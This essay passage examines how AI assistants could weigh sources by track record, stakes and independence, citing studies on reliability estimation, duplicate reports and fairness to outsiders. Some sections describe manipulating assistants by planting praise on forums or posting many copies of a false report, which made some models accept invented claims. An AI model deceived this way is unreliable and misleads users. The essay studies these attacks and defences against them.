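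A more respectable approach is to appear in publications that assistants already rely on. 5WPR's *Brands Should Stop Asking Which Publications AI Models "Trust" Most* (2026), a marketing page from a public relations firm, advises brands to find out which publications assistants cite when answering customers' questions and to seek coverage there. Winning a favourable review is not dishonest, but the assistant may treat the publication's standing as evidence about the product without any indication that a publicist suggested the article. The firm sells this service, and many of the page's figures come from other marketing companies.

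The value of a proxy can apparently change quickly. Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations fell from an average of 3.83% in late July and early August 2026 to about 0.52% in mid-August, and nobody has confirmed why. Anyone who had paid to plant praise on Reddit would have lost most of the benefit within days. Unannounced changes to w therefore make faking riskier, but they also make it harder for honest publishers and outside auditors to understand how an assistant judges sources.

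Signs of a good reputation are harder to fake when they require real work. 5WPR describes a study of 100 health questions in which more than 75% of the 615 sources that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro cited came from trusted institutions such as the Mayo Clinic and Britain's National Health Service. 5WPR tells health brands that coverage in lifestyle magazines won't substitute for clinical evidence. If a skincare company responded by funding a proper trial, it would spend its marketing budget on finding out whether the product works. The assistant would still need to check who paid for the trial, as with the cancer studies that Goldman cites, but the trial would be better evidence than a magazine's name.

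## How could an assistant weight sources well?

An assistant could choose among at least five rules. It could ignore the source and judge only the content, believe only sites on an approved list, weight each site by its domain rating, score each source's track record, or estimate what the source has at stake in the claim. A good rule has to produce accurate answers, keep working when people try to fake whatever it rewards, and let good but unknown sources earn weight.

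| Rule | Accuracy | Resistance to faking | Openness to newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the source | Good for claims the assistant can check, poor for testimony | Fake names gain nothing, but invented evidence does | Complete |
| Approved list | Good on average, but misses specialists | High until somebody buys or hacks a listed site | None until the list's owner admits them |
| Domain ratings | Good for telling the best sites from the worst, weak for single stories | Moderate, since part of a rating rewards visible practices | Low, because many small sites have no rating |
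| Track records | Best where people have checked similar claims | High if the record includes hard claims | Good after a few dozen checked claims |
| Estimated stakes | Plausible where exposure is likely, but untested | Depends on confirming who would lose what | Open to anyone with something to lose |

An assistant can judge a proof without considering its source, but it can't judge testimony that way. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales gave four models news reports about invented people, some true in the invented world and some false. The models accepted the false reports about as often as the true ones, because nothing in the text distinguished them.

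Giving each type of source a fixed weight helps when bad sources are easy to recognise. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's relevance score by a fixed weight for its source type. This raised the share of good documents among the top five results from 48% to 72% on a collection of 120 health documents. But the documents had labels that identified the poor sources, and a filter company posing as a newspaper wouldn't label itself a poor source.

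Track records look best overall, but hardly anybody has compiled them. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate reliability automatically.

### Estimating reliability by cross-checking

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built a system that learns which sources to trust by comparing their answers. It starts by giving every source the same weight. For each of a set of test questions, it writes a separate answer from each source's documents and provisionally accepts the answer with the most weight behind it. It then scores each source:

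estimated reliability = answers that match the accepted answer ÷ all answers the source gave

A source that has nothing on a question doesn't lose points for it. The system turns each score into a new weight,

weight = number of sources × estimated reliability − 1

and repeats the process until the weights settle. If each of six sources could give a different answer, a source that guessed would match the accepted one about a sixth of the time, and its weight would be zero.

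In one of their examples, the question was when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would begin. Two of six sources gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three had no answer. A simple vote would pick 2018, but the system had estimated the first two sources' reliability at 0.26 and 0.32 and the third's at 0.89. The formula gave 2017 a weight of 4.34 and 2018 a weight of 1.48, so the system correctly answered 2017.

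Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on two politicians and a news account on X, checking each of their claims against Google News. The method estimated that 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0% of the claims were true, and the actual figures were 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8%. These are good estimates, though the politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, so at least one fact-checker had already written about each of them. The method would find much less written about a local lead test, and Hwang and colleagues say specialised topics remain difficult. They also warn that a reliable account can suddenly start spreading falsehoods if somebody hacks it.

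Cross-checking measures agreement, which is not always accuracy. Suppose nine sites cover a subject and five of them give the same false answers to the test questions. The false answers win the first round by five votes to four. The five sites then score 100% and the four accurate ones score 0%, and further rounds repeat the mistake. The system therefore needs some answers already established elsewhere, such as official election results.

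Methods for weighting sources are older than language models. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier methods that alternate between estimating which sources are reliable and estimating which claims are true. Some estimate a source's reliability separately for each subject, because a source can be reliable on one and unreliable on another. *CrEst* (2025) similarly estimates the credibility of individual documents, based on how much each differs from the others retrieved with it. Such a method would presumably rate a batch of near-identical copies as credible.

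### How quickly should a newcomer earn trust?

An assistant has to decide what to assume about a source with no track record. A common approach is to describe its belief about the source's reliability with a Beta distribution. Beta(8,2) is roughly what you would believe after seeing a source get eight claims right and two wrong. The mean is the first number divided by the sum of the two, here 0.80. Each correct claim adds one to the first number, and each wrong claim adds one to the second.

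Suppose an assistant estimates each source's accuracy with a Beta distribution. It starts an established outlet at Beta(8,2), with a mean of 0.80, because of its reputation, and an unknown newsletter at Beta(1,1), with a mean of 0.50. Fact-checkers then find that 18 of the newsletter's next 20 claims were right, which moves it to Beta(19,3), with a mean of 0.86, above the outlet. If the outlet also gets 18 of 20 right, its mean rises to 0.87, and the gap between the two almost disappears.

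The same calculation applies to the two sources with records on water tests. The famous national newspaper, starting at Beta(8,2), falls to 0.67 after getting 12 of 20 results right. The retired chemist, starting at Beta(1,1), rises to 0.91 after getting 19 of 20 right.

How firmly the assistant holds its starting belief matters as much as the belief itself. Beta(10,10) also has a mean of 0.50, but a newsletter that started there would reach only 0.70 after its 18 correct claims, still below an established outlet that nobody had checked. A developer could unintentionally shut out newcomers this way.

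Beta(1,1) has the opposite problem, because four correct claims in a row bring a newcomer to 0.83, and a faker could publish four true stories in an afternoon. A more cautious assistant could score each source by a lower bound that it is 95% sure the source's reliability exceeds. That bound is 0.57 for the established outlet, 0.55 for the newcomer with four correct claims, and 0.73 for the newsletter with 18 out of 20. But a source with no record gets 0.05, so the assistant would never learn about new sources unless it went looking for claims to check.

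Caution doesn't protect the assistant from a source that publishes twenty true weather reports before telling one profitable lie. When the assistant judges a claim, it should count toward the source's track record only earlier claims that were on the same subject as the new one and still uncertain when the source made them. It also needs to track how often the source reports an event when it happened and how often it reports one when it didn't, because a likelihood ratio depends on both.

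### Judging a site by its links and readers

If nobody has checked a site's claims, its connections may offer some evidence. The mapping of links between 17,000 news sites by Burdisso and colleagues supports several scoring methods, which differ in how easy they are to fake. One looks at the sites that link to a given site:

site's score = starting value + γ × sum of (share of another site's links that lead here × that site's score)

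The starting value is 1 for a site known to be reliable, −1 for one known to be unreliable, and 0 for any other site. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant connections count less. If γ is 0.5 and a newspaper with a score of 1 sends a tenth of its links to the chemist's blog, the blog's score rises by 0.05.

Another method scores a site by where its own links lead. A fake local newspaper could score well by linking only to Reuters, but that wouldn't help it under the first method, since Reuters wouldn't link back. A third method combines the two and gives credit only for links from reliable sites. This makes a good score harder to fake but puts new sites at a disadvantage, because a site that nobody links to can't score above 0, and Burdisso and colleagues class a score of 0 or less as unreliable.

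Sharing patterns are weaker evidence. In *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) classified news sites as reliable, questionable or unreliable using their articles and data on which sites people shared in the same Telegram chats. Their best model agreed with expert ratings 63% of the time, compared with 55% for a model that read the same articles without the sharing data. It recognised only 101 of 171 unreliable sites. That may be good enough for choosing which sites to examine first, but an assistant shouldn't use it to decide between two pages.

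The political mix of a site's readers is also some evidence of its reliability. In 2022, Saumya Bhadani and colleagues compared the browsing of several thousand Americans with NewsGuard's ratings and found that sites with politically varied audiences tended to have higher ratings. Recommendations that took this variety into account were more trustworthy. The result fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's argument that an outlet with readers on both sides has less to gain from slanting its stories. But a specialist site with few readers would be hard to score, and someone who knew about the rule could use automated visitors to fake a politically varied audience.

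### Getting a model to use the weights

Even accurate reliability scores help only if the model uses them. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, found that writing "high", "medium" or "low" credibility beside each document helped older models only a little, and sometimes not at all. So they trained smaller models to use the labels. They gave GPT-3.5 about 15,000 questions with the correct answers and documents labelled by relevance, had it write explanations that referred to the labels, and then fine-tuned the smaller models to produce such explanations.

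One test used news quizzes in which three quarters of the articles were fake. Mistral-7B answered 20% of the questions correctly without credibility labels on the articles and 32% with them. A version trained to use labels answered 61% correctly, although the documents in its training examples were labelled only for relevance, not source reliability. Discarding the low-credibility documents worked less well than keeping and labelling them, because some contained useful information.

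In this test, the labels were always right about which articles were fake. The training therefore showed that a model can learn to follow good ratings, but an assistant still needs a source of ratings. If it learned to follow ratings closely, it would also follow the wrong ones.

Newer models still seem to weight sources poorly. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that bigger and newer models were better at accepting true claims and resisting false ones, but no better at giving reliable sources more weight. How far a model changed its answer correlated at only 0.09 with expert ratings of the source, and at 0.46 with the model's own rating, which it gave just before answering. So the models rated sources differently from the experts and only loosely followed their own ratings.

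Asking a model to think about reliability may not be enough either. In a preliminary test in *ConflictScore* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b judged how trustworthy its documents were before rewriting its answers. Its score on a set of questions about common misconceptions rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. It seems safer to have an ordinary program calculate the weights and then check whether the answer reflects them.

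### Counting origins instead of pages

An assistant that weights each source correctly can still be badly wrong if it counts the same evidence several times. Suppose you think a claim has a 30% chance of being true, and a source with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 reports it. A source has that ratio if its reputational stake deters it from publishing four fifths of the falsehoods it is tempted to publish.

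| Reports found | Combined ratio | Belief that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 4.5 | 66% |
| Five copies of it, wrongly counted as independent | 1,845 | 99.9% |
| Two independent reports | 20.25 | 90% |

The assistant should be 66% confident in the claim whether it sees the single report or all five copies. Counting each copy as separate evidence would make it almost certain of a claim that has a one in three chance of being false.

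Real cases often fall between copying and independence. Two reporters may write different stories after the same press conference. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for what *k* such sources are worth when their errors have a correlation of ρ:

equivalent number of independent sources = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 1, five sources count as one. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 1.7, which in the example would raise your belief to roughly 84%. The formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve, so it is only a rough guide for yes-or-no claims.

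*Split the Labor* (2026) describes a way to build such discounts into a program. The program adds the logarithms of the likelihood ratios instead of multiplying the ratios, and shrinks the total for each group of sources that depend on one another. It also treats silence as evidence. In the lead case, the local newspaper would publish no story in 10 of every 100 towns where the water failed and in 95 of every 100 where it passed. If one town in ten fails, finding no story lowers the chance of failure from 10% to about 1%. This works only if the assistant's search would have found a story had there been one.

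A simpler remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this by asking four models to judge a yes-or-no fact from six reports, three from each of two sources. The prompt stated how closely the reports from one source depended on each other. When the three reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction. With it, they discarded two thirds of the evidence, and their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the instruction's effect on each model before using it.

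On the web, the assistant first has to find out which reports are copies. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. When they examined 150 of the matched pairs, most were news agency stories, articles shared by newspapers with the same owner, or licensed material. The search wrongly matched 27 of these pairs, usually because two pages contained the same standard text, such as a login notice.

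Copies of a report made some models much more likely to accept its claims. Phi4, a small Microsoft model, accepted 21% of lies about invented people after reading one report and 90% after reading three identical ones from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose only from 64% to 76%, which could be chance. But when a note described all the reports as reprints of one story, Gemini rejected every claim, including the true ones and those it would have accepted from a single report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning.

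Metales and colleagues had more success by removing the copies and showing the model one report from each group. They inserted invented claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles. Removing copies cut the share of lies that phi4 accepted from around 60% to 9%, while the share of truths it accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Rewritten copies were harder to catch because they shared little wording with the original. For these, the researchers measured how many of a report's names, dates, figures and quotations were missing from the earlier one:

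novelty = details that are new in the later report ÷ all details in the later report

The test counted a report as a copy if its novelty was below 0.4. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. With the test, phi4 accepted 14% of lies in rewritten articles, or 34% if the rewriter also invented a few details. The test caught only 11 of 63 articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add something new.

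Removing copies is safer than requiring a certain number of separate reports. If a detector catches 92% of copies and somebody posts ten copies of a lie, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. A missed copy would look like a second origin, so a rule that accepts any claim with two apparent origins would accept the lie, and posting more copies would make this more likely. The rule would also reject every true story that only one reporter had found. Fine-tuning can make a model less sensitive to repetition, but neither fine-tuning nor removing copies helps when two sites agree on a lie and each write their own story.

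*Grading the Narrators* (2026) borrows from the Islamic scholars who assessed reports about the Prophet Muhammad by examining each person in the chain that passed them on. Its system raises the grade of a weakly supported claim only if a separate chain supports it. In one test, the researchers left out two later volumes of a work because they shared authors with the first. An assistant could likewise decline to count a newspaper's sister papers as separate support for its claims.

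### A procedure for one claim

An assistant can apply these methods in an order that avoids wasted work. For example, a search on the resident's question about the lead test might also find a television station's page and a new post by the retired chemist, both reporting that the water failed.

The assistant should first confirm who published each source. An ordinary program can check whether the department's page is at the department's real web address and whether the chemist's post is on her usual blog. Models can't be relied on to do this themselves. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), the claimed origin of a piece of evidence changes how much weight models give it, even when nothing shows that the claim is true.

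Next, the assistant should determine whether it can check the claim without relying on whoever reported it. If the laboratory's certificate is online, the assistant can compare the reading with the legal limit. The newspaper's reputation then no longer matters much, though the assistant still has to trust the laboratory's measurement.

If there is no certificate, the assistant should estimate each source's stake in this particular claim by asking what the source gains if residents believe it, how likely a falsehood is to be exposed, and what the source would then lose. Here the department gains from an all-clear, while the newspaper would face an angry department the next morning if it were wrong. Prompting models to consider motives slightly improved their judgements of sponsored videos.

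The assistant would then consider the source's record on the topic. That record already reflects the stakes the source faced in the past, so giving an outlet more weight for its accuracy and again for the stakes that kept it accurate would count the same evidence twice. The estimated stakes should change the weight only if the record is thin, or if the temptation to mislead or the risk of exposure is different this time. For example, a water department that has accurately reported its test results, all of them passes, has never faced the temptation to hide a failure.

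The assistant should then count how many sources got their information independently. The television station's page contains no name or figure that the newspaper's story lacks, so it adds no evidence. The chemist phoned the laboratory herself, so her post counts separately. Suppose she would confirm 95 of every 100 true reports of failure and 20 of every 100 false ones. The newspaper's story and the department's all-clear had left the odds even, and her post multiplies them by 4.75, which gives an 83% chance that the water failed.

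Finally, the assistant should tell the resident what its answer is based on. It could say that the water probably failed, that the newspaper and a chemist who contacted the laboratory report this, that the department denies it, and that the laboratory's certificate would settle it. Every ratio in the calculation is an estimate, so the assistant shouldn't present "83%" as a measurement. It should check whether reasonable changes to the ratios would alter the answer. If the chemist's factor were 2 instead of 4.75, the probability would be 67%, and "probably" would still be fair.

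The full procedure would be excessive for checking a shop's opening hours, so the assistant could save it for cases where sources conflict or a mistake would do harm.

### Three judgements instead of one

A single score for each page would merge the judgements of authenticity, source credibility and argument quality that Loi wants kept apart. A page might score 0.4 out of 1 because it contains a strong argument falsely attributed to a famous chemist, in which case the assistant should disregard the name and keep the argument. Another page might get the same score because it contains a weak argument that the chemist really did write, in which case the assistant should accept the attribution but give the argument little weight.

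The assistant can let one judgement affect another if it explains how. For instance, an argument for replacing the pipes may depend on a lead reading that only the author has seen. Loi adds that credibility depends on what a source is in a position to know. An oncologist has better access than a nutritionist to evidence on whether chemotherapy works, and that access matters more than the job title.

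Loi also proposes that a system's judgements of sources should stay the same when somebody rephrases the question without changing the evidence. A developer could test this by asking about the lead result as a worried parent and then as an official. The assistant could change its tone, but it should believe the same source both times.

### What the developers ask for

Published guidance from the main developers covers parts of this procedure, mostly in general terms. Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, Claude can reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. This distinction is based on track records, and the passage doesn't mention motives or copies.

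By default, OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 didn't let a web page give the model orders, but it was less definite about when the model should believe what the page said. Under the version that replaced it in October 2026, models should be truthful about what they know and what they are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This matches the last step of the procedure. OpenAI presumably now leaves it to the model to judge how to weigh a newspaper against a water department. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

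Google's best-known guidance on judging sources, the *Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, is more detailed, but Google wrote it for the human contractors who assess search results. Their ratings don't directly change a page's ranking. The 2025 edition treats trust as more important than experience, expertise or authority. It tells raters to look for what independent sources say about a site and to prefer that to the site's description of itself. It also tells them to give less credence to a manufacturer's praise of its own product, because of the conflict of interest, and not to mark down a small organisation because nobody has written about it.

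Google's guidelines come closest to the procedure in how they treat identity, motives and newcomers. But raters using them assess one page at a time, so the guidelines don't help much in deciding whether five pages have one origin. Publishers also can't learn from any of the three companies' documents how much weight an assistant gives their pages, or how to show that the weight is wrong.

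## Who loses when sources without a reputation are discounted?

Giving extra weight to sources with a reputation at stake means giving less to everyone else, including some people who are telling the truth. In the lead case, the Reddit user may really work at the laboratory and may have taken a risk by posting. If the assistant ignores the post, the resident misses a piece of evidence and the Reddit user goes unheard.

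### When disbelief is an injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker argued in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) that disbelief can wrong a speaker. She calls it testimonial injustice when a hearer believes a speaker too little because of prejudice, typically about sex, race or class. In one of her examples, from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has killed her partner, but the victim's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. Fricker thinks he not only lets a murderer go free but also insults Marge as a knower, someone able to inform others.

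Fricker doesn't count every undeserved doubt as an injustice. A hearer who has good grounds for thinking that liars avoid eye contact, and so doubts an honest but shy person, has made an innocent mistake. Prejudice differs because it resists contrary evidence. A developer could test an assistant for prejudice by adding a documented record of accurate claims to an unknown writer's page. If the assistant then gives the page barely more weight, caution is a poor explanation for the discount.

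Caution alone can still disadvantage honest people. Suppose 100 Reddit accounts claim to belong to laboratory workers. Twenty really do, and they are as reliable as the local newspaper, reporting a failure in 90% of cases where the water failed and 5% where it passed. The 80 impostors report a failure half the time, whatever the result. A post reporting a failure from a random account then has a likelihood ratio of 58/41, or about 1.4. That is the right weight for an assistant that can't tell the accounts apart, but the same post from any of the 20 real workers deserves a ratio of 18.

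Elizabeth Anderson pointed out in a 2012 article that such a policy can be unjust even if nobody applying it is prejudiced. Hearers may sensibly rely on signs of credibility such as education or standard grammar, but some groups have had much less chance to acquire them. Reputation proxies are also unequally available, since a neighbourhood that never had a newspaper has no long-established local source for an assistant to recognise. Fricker also describes an injustice in which nobody asks the speaker at all, and something similar happens when a search engine never retrieves the neighbourhood's Facebook group.

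Believing strangers also harms people. If the assistant gave all 100 accounts the weight that the 20 deserve, the impostors would mislead residents, and those with no other source of information would probably suffer most. A fairer solution is to make it easier for honest strangers to show they are reliable, for example through a track record.

The evidence that models are prejudiced against sources because of their identity is mixed. Most of the models Schuster and colleagues tested slightly favoured women, whereas some studies have found that people consider men more credible. But the models that marked down statements from "a person from China" were responding to the source's identity rather than to any track record. An assistant can also err by treating a source's lack of reputation as evidence that its claim is false.

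### Outsiders who were right

In April 2014 Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River without treating it to prevent corrosion, and lead from old pipes got into the supply. Residents complained for months. In early 2015 tests of LeeAnne Walters's tap water found 104 and then 397 parts per billion of lead, against a federal action level of 15. That July a spokesman for the state's environmental agency said that anyone worried about lead in Flint's water could relax. The state acknowledged the problem only in the autumn, after outside scientists had tested hundreds of homes and a local paediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, had found rising lead levels in children's blood. An assistant that ranked government agencies first and individuals last, as most of the models Schuster and colleagues studied did, would have sided with the agency over the residents.

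Harry Markopolos, a little-known financial analyst in Boston, began warning the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2000 that Bernard Madoff's investment returns were impossible. Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, had a major reputation to lose, yet his fraud did not collapse until December 2008. The SEC's inspector general later found that staff doubted Markopolos partly because he was neither an insider nor an investor, and partly because they suspected he wanted a reward. A careful assistant should also consider a source's motives, but the SEC staff used those motives as a reason not to check Markopolos's arithmetic.

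A third case is a proof, which readers can check without trusting its source. In 2011 someone on the anonymous message board 4chan asked how many episodes you would have to watch to see a 14-episode cartoon in every possible order. Another anonymous user posted a proof that it would take at least 93.9 billion. Mathematicians noticed the proof in 2018, checked it, and wrote it up with "Anonymous 4chan Poster" as first author.

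An assistant can't learn from these cases how often outsiders are right, because people remember the cases in which outsiders were right. Suppose 10,000 anonymous posts contradict an official statement and 100 of them are correct. Journalists will later write about some of the 100 and almost none of the other 9,900. Somebody who read only those articles would think outsiders are usually right, although believing every such post would be a mistake 99 times in 100. People could also underestimate how often outsiders are right, because some are right and never vindicated. To measure the rate, researchers would have to collect disputes between outsiders and institutions before anyone knew the outcome, and then follow all of them.

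The cases are more useful as a guide to what the assistant should look for. Walters had test results, Markopolos had calculations and the 4chan user had a proof. An assistant that checked evidence before reputation would have had reason to take all three seriously.

### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers are the hardest case for a rule based on reputational stakes. An employee who reveals a failed test may lose a job, a career or a home, so the stake is often much larger than a newspaper's. But the employee can't show that stake without giving a name, which makes the loss likely. Anybody can write "I could be fired for this", so the sentence alone doesn't show that the writer has anything to lose.

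Even proof that a whistleblower took a risk would mainly show that they are sincere, since an employer may sack someone for a false accusation as readily as for a true one.

The usual solution is for somebody with a reputation to check the whistleblower's identity and vouch for it. Frances Haugen was an anonymous source for *The Wall Street Journal*'s 2021 articles on Facebook, and revealed her name only after they had begun to appear. Until then, readers who believed the articles were relying on the newspaper, which knew who she was and had the company's internal documents. Similarly, the SEC lets tipsters stay anonymous if they file through a lawyer, and may pay them 10% to 30% of the money collected if the tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Because the reward depends on the case succeeding, it favors accurate tips.

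Other intermediaries confirm less. Blind, an app for discussing employers, lets users post without giving their names once they verify a work email address. In the example of the 100 accounts, a check like this would exclude most of the impostors and raise the ratio from 1.4 towards 18. It wouldn't show whether a particular employee had seen the test result or held a grudge.

An assistant should not try to identify an anonymous writer to decide how much weight to give a post, because it might succeed, and the user could be the writer's employer. It can instead look for details that somebody could check without knowing the writer's name, such as a sample number or a test date, and tell the resident that the post includes them but is unconfirmed.

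### Does a citation lead to more citations?

A small early advantage could grow, because a source that assistants cite may become better known and so more likely to be cited again. Khan and colleagues warn that the way a company's name appears in training text can affect how often models recommend it. All the models Schuster and colleagues tested favoured more popular sources.

In the simplest model, two equally accurate newspapers start with one citation each, and each new citation goes to one of them with a probability equal to its share so far. In the long run every split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one newspaper ends up with more than 90% of the citations. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts found a milder version of this effect in a 2006 experiment with more than 14,000 people choosing among unfamiliar songs. When participants could see how often others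 had downloaded each song, popular songs became more popular, and the most popular songs differed between groups. Quality still had some effect, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

For news sites, though, a citation may not bring readers. The education company Chegg and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google over AI Overviews, and Chegg said the feature was reducing its traffic. Judge Amit Mehta ruled for Google (Rao, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, 2026). In March 2026 he also dismissed a suit by owners of local news sites in Arkansas and Mississippi, finding that they lacked standing and hadn't plausibly alleged that Google had monopoly power in online news (Law360, *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools*, 2026). Neither ruling depended on whether Overviews reduce traffic. If they do, an outlet may lose income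 even if being cited improves its reputation.

That combination would be bad for the weighting rule itself. The rule relies on newspapers' fear of losing readers, and assistants could weaken that fear by taking those readers. A newspaper with less future income has less to lose by lying. If assistants took half the income of the source that would lie only for a gain above 45, it would lie for any gain above 22.5.

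A defender of the rule can answer that entrenching the best sources is harmless. That is true as long as those sources lose standing when they make mistakes. Since a model's training text may describe a newspaper as it was ten years ago, developers would need to check the favoured sources as regularly as they check newcomers.

### Do the ratings favour one political side?

Conservatives have long suspected that "reputable" means "liberal" in practice. The ratings that Yang and Menczer collected from models offer some evidence for this, as do the news stories that models chose once they could see the outlets' names. But Loi found no general pattern by political side in how models scored arguments.

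A gap in ratings does not prove bias, because outlets popular with one side may be less accurate. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tried to avoid the possible political bias of professional raters by asking ordinary Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. In their 2019 study, Democrats trusted mainstream outlets much more than Republicans did, but both groups trusted those outlets more than hyperpartisan and fake news sites. When the researchers weighted the two groups equally, the public's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

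Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues, including Rand, applied ratings of this kind to links that 9,000 Twitter users had shared around the 2020 election. Pro-Trump users shared many more links to low-quality sites than pro-Biden users did, even when only Republicans' ratings counted, so liberal raters are unlikely to explain the result. But the public may know a site only by its reputation, and the study measured what people shared, not how accurate a typical conservative outlet is. Blind checks of random stories from both sides would be a better test, but nobody seems to have run them.

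Even if the average difference is real, it doesn't justify trusting an outlet less because of its politics. The assistant should judge a conservative newspaper with a good record by that record. It should also treat the same error the same way whichever side made it.

In the United States, the dispute has become a legal one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused NewsGuard in November 2024 of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. In May 2025 the FTC demanded records of NewsGuard's ratings and methods going back to 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard says that its criteria are apolitical and that the agency is punishing it for its journalism. The FTC replied that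 NewsGuard had shown neither that the agency retaliated seriously enough to deter it from speaking nor that anything it published had caused the agency to act. In a separate case, a judge found in August 2025 that Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, was likely to show that a similar FTC demand was retaliatory (Chen and Moore (2025), in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*).

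The FTC withdrew both demands in April 2026, along with one to the Global Disinformation Index, after settling with three large advertising agencies. The *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas binds one of them, WPP, for ten years. WPP may not steer advertising away from publishers because of labels such as "misinformation" or because they break a third party's journalistic standards, unless an advertiser expressly asks it to. WPP admitted no wrongdoing, and the order doesn't protect fraudulent content. The FTC says that, with a later order against Havas, all the "Big Six" agencies are now under such restrictions.

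NewsGuard argues that the FTC's orders stop it from selling to the agencies. A judge refused to block the FTC's actions because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. In October 2026, an appeals panel questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm the company had suffered (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). The panel doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

These orders affect the evidence an assistant would use to judge sources, though none of them specifies which sources to trust. An outlet now loses less advertising when it gets a low rating, so it has less to lose by publishing falsehoods. Raters also have a reason to fear giving conservative outlets low scores. If that fear changes their ratings, a high score for such an outlet becomes weaker evidence that it is reliable, and a low score becomes stronger evidence that it isn't, as with Morris's advisers who worry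 about looking biased.

Assistants may face similar pressure directly. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a draft policy statement about accuracy in AI. Masnick argues in *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) that the statement would let the agency punish companies whose models give answers it dislikes. Masnick is a fierce critic of the FTC, but any developer who publishes a weighting rule should expect governments to take an interest in it.

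### When everyone makes the same mistake

An assistant's weighting rule affects all its users, not just the readers of one newspaper. Suppose 1,000 residents each consult a different source about the water, and each source has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. About 100 residents will be misinformed, and a majority almost never will be. Now suppose they all ask one assistant that is wrong only 5% of the time. The average number of misinformed residents falls to 50, but one time in twenty all 1,000 are wrong. If they vote on whether to replace the pipes, they will make the wrong decision more often with the assistant, even though it is more accurate than their separate sources.

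In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that, in a model of hiring, firms can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what any one of them used before.

Switching between assistants may not help much. Yang and Menczer found a correlation of 0.88 between the ratings that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model gave to news sites. However, assistants that search the web often cite quite different pages, so their answers may vary more than their ratings of sources do. People also shared errors when most newspapers printed the same agency reports. A developer can correct a shared error for everybody at once, but only if somebody notices it, which is less likely when no neighbour has heard anything different.

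Khan and colleagues suggest letting users adjust which sources their assistant gives more weight to. Different users' assistants would then make the same errors less often, but many users would probably choose settings that favour their own side's outlets.

### What the assistant has to lose

The assistant is also a source, so the resident could ask what its developer would lose if the answer were false. Customers might leave, but only if they found out. A newspaper prints the same story for everyone, including the people it describes, but an assistant answers in private and may answer differently the next time. People are therefore unlikely to expose any one error.

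Courts are now deciding how much developers can lose. A Munich court has treated Google's AI Overviews as Google's own statements (Moody, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, 2026). The Overviews had confused two publishers with other companies and linked them to scams, a connection none of the cited pages made. The court issued a temporary injunction, which Google is challenging (MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026). If the reasoning survives, a developer can't escape responsibility for a claim by linking to a reputable page that doesn't support it.

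American law is less settled. Section 230, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, doesn't cover AI-generated content, according to the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). But OpenAI won an early case in May 2025, when a Georgia judge ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled this way partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong and because the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it.

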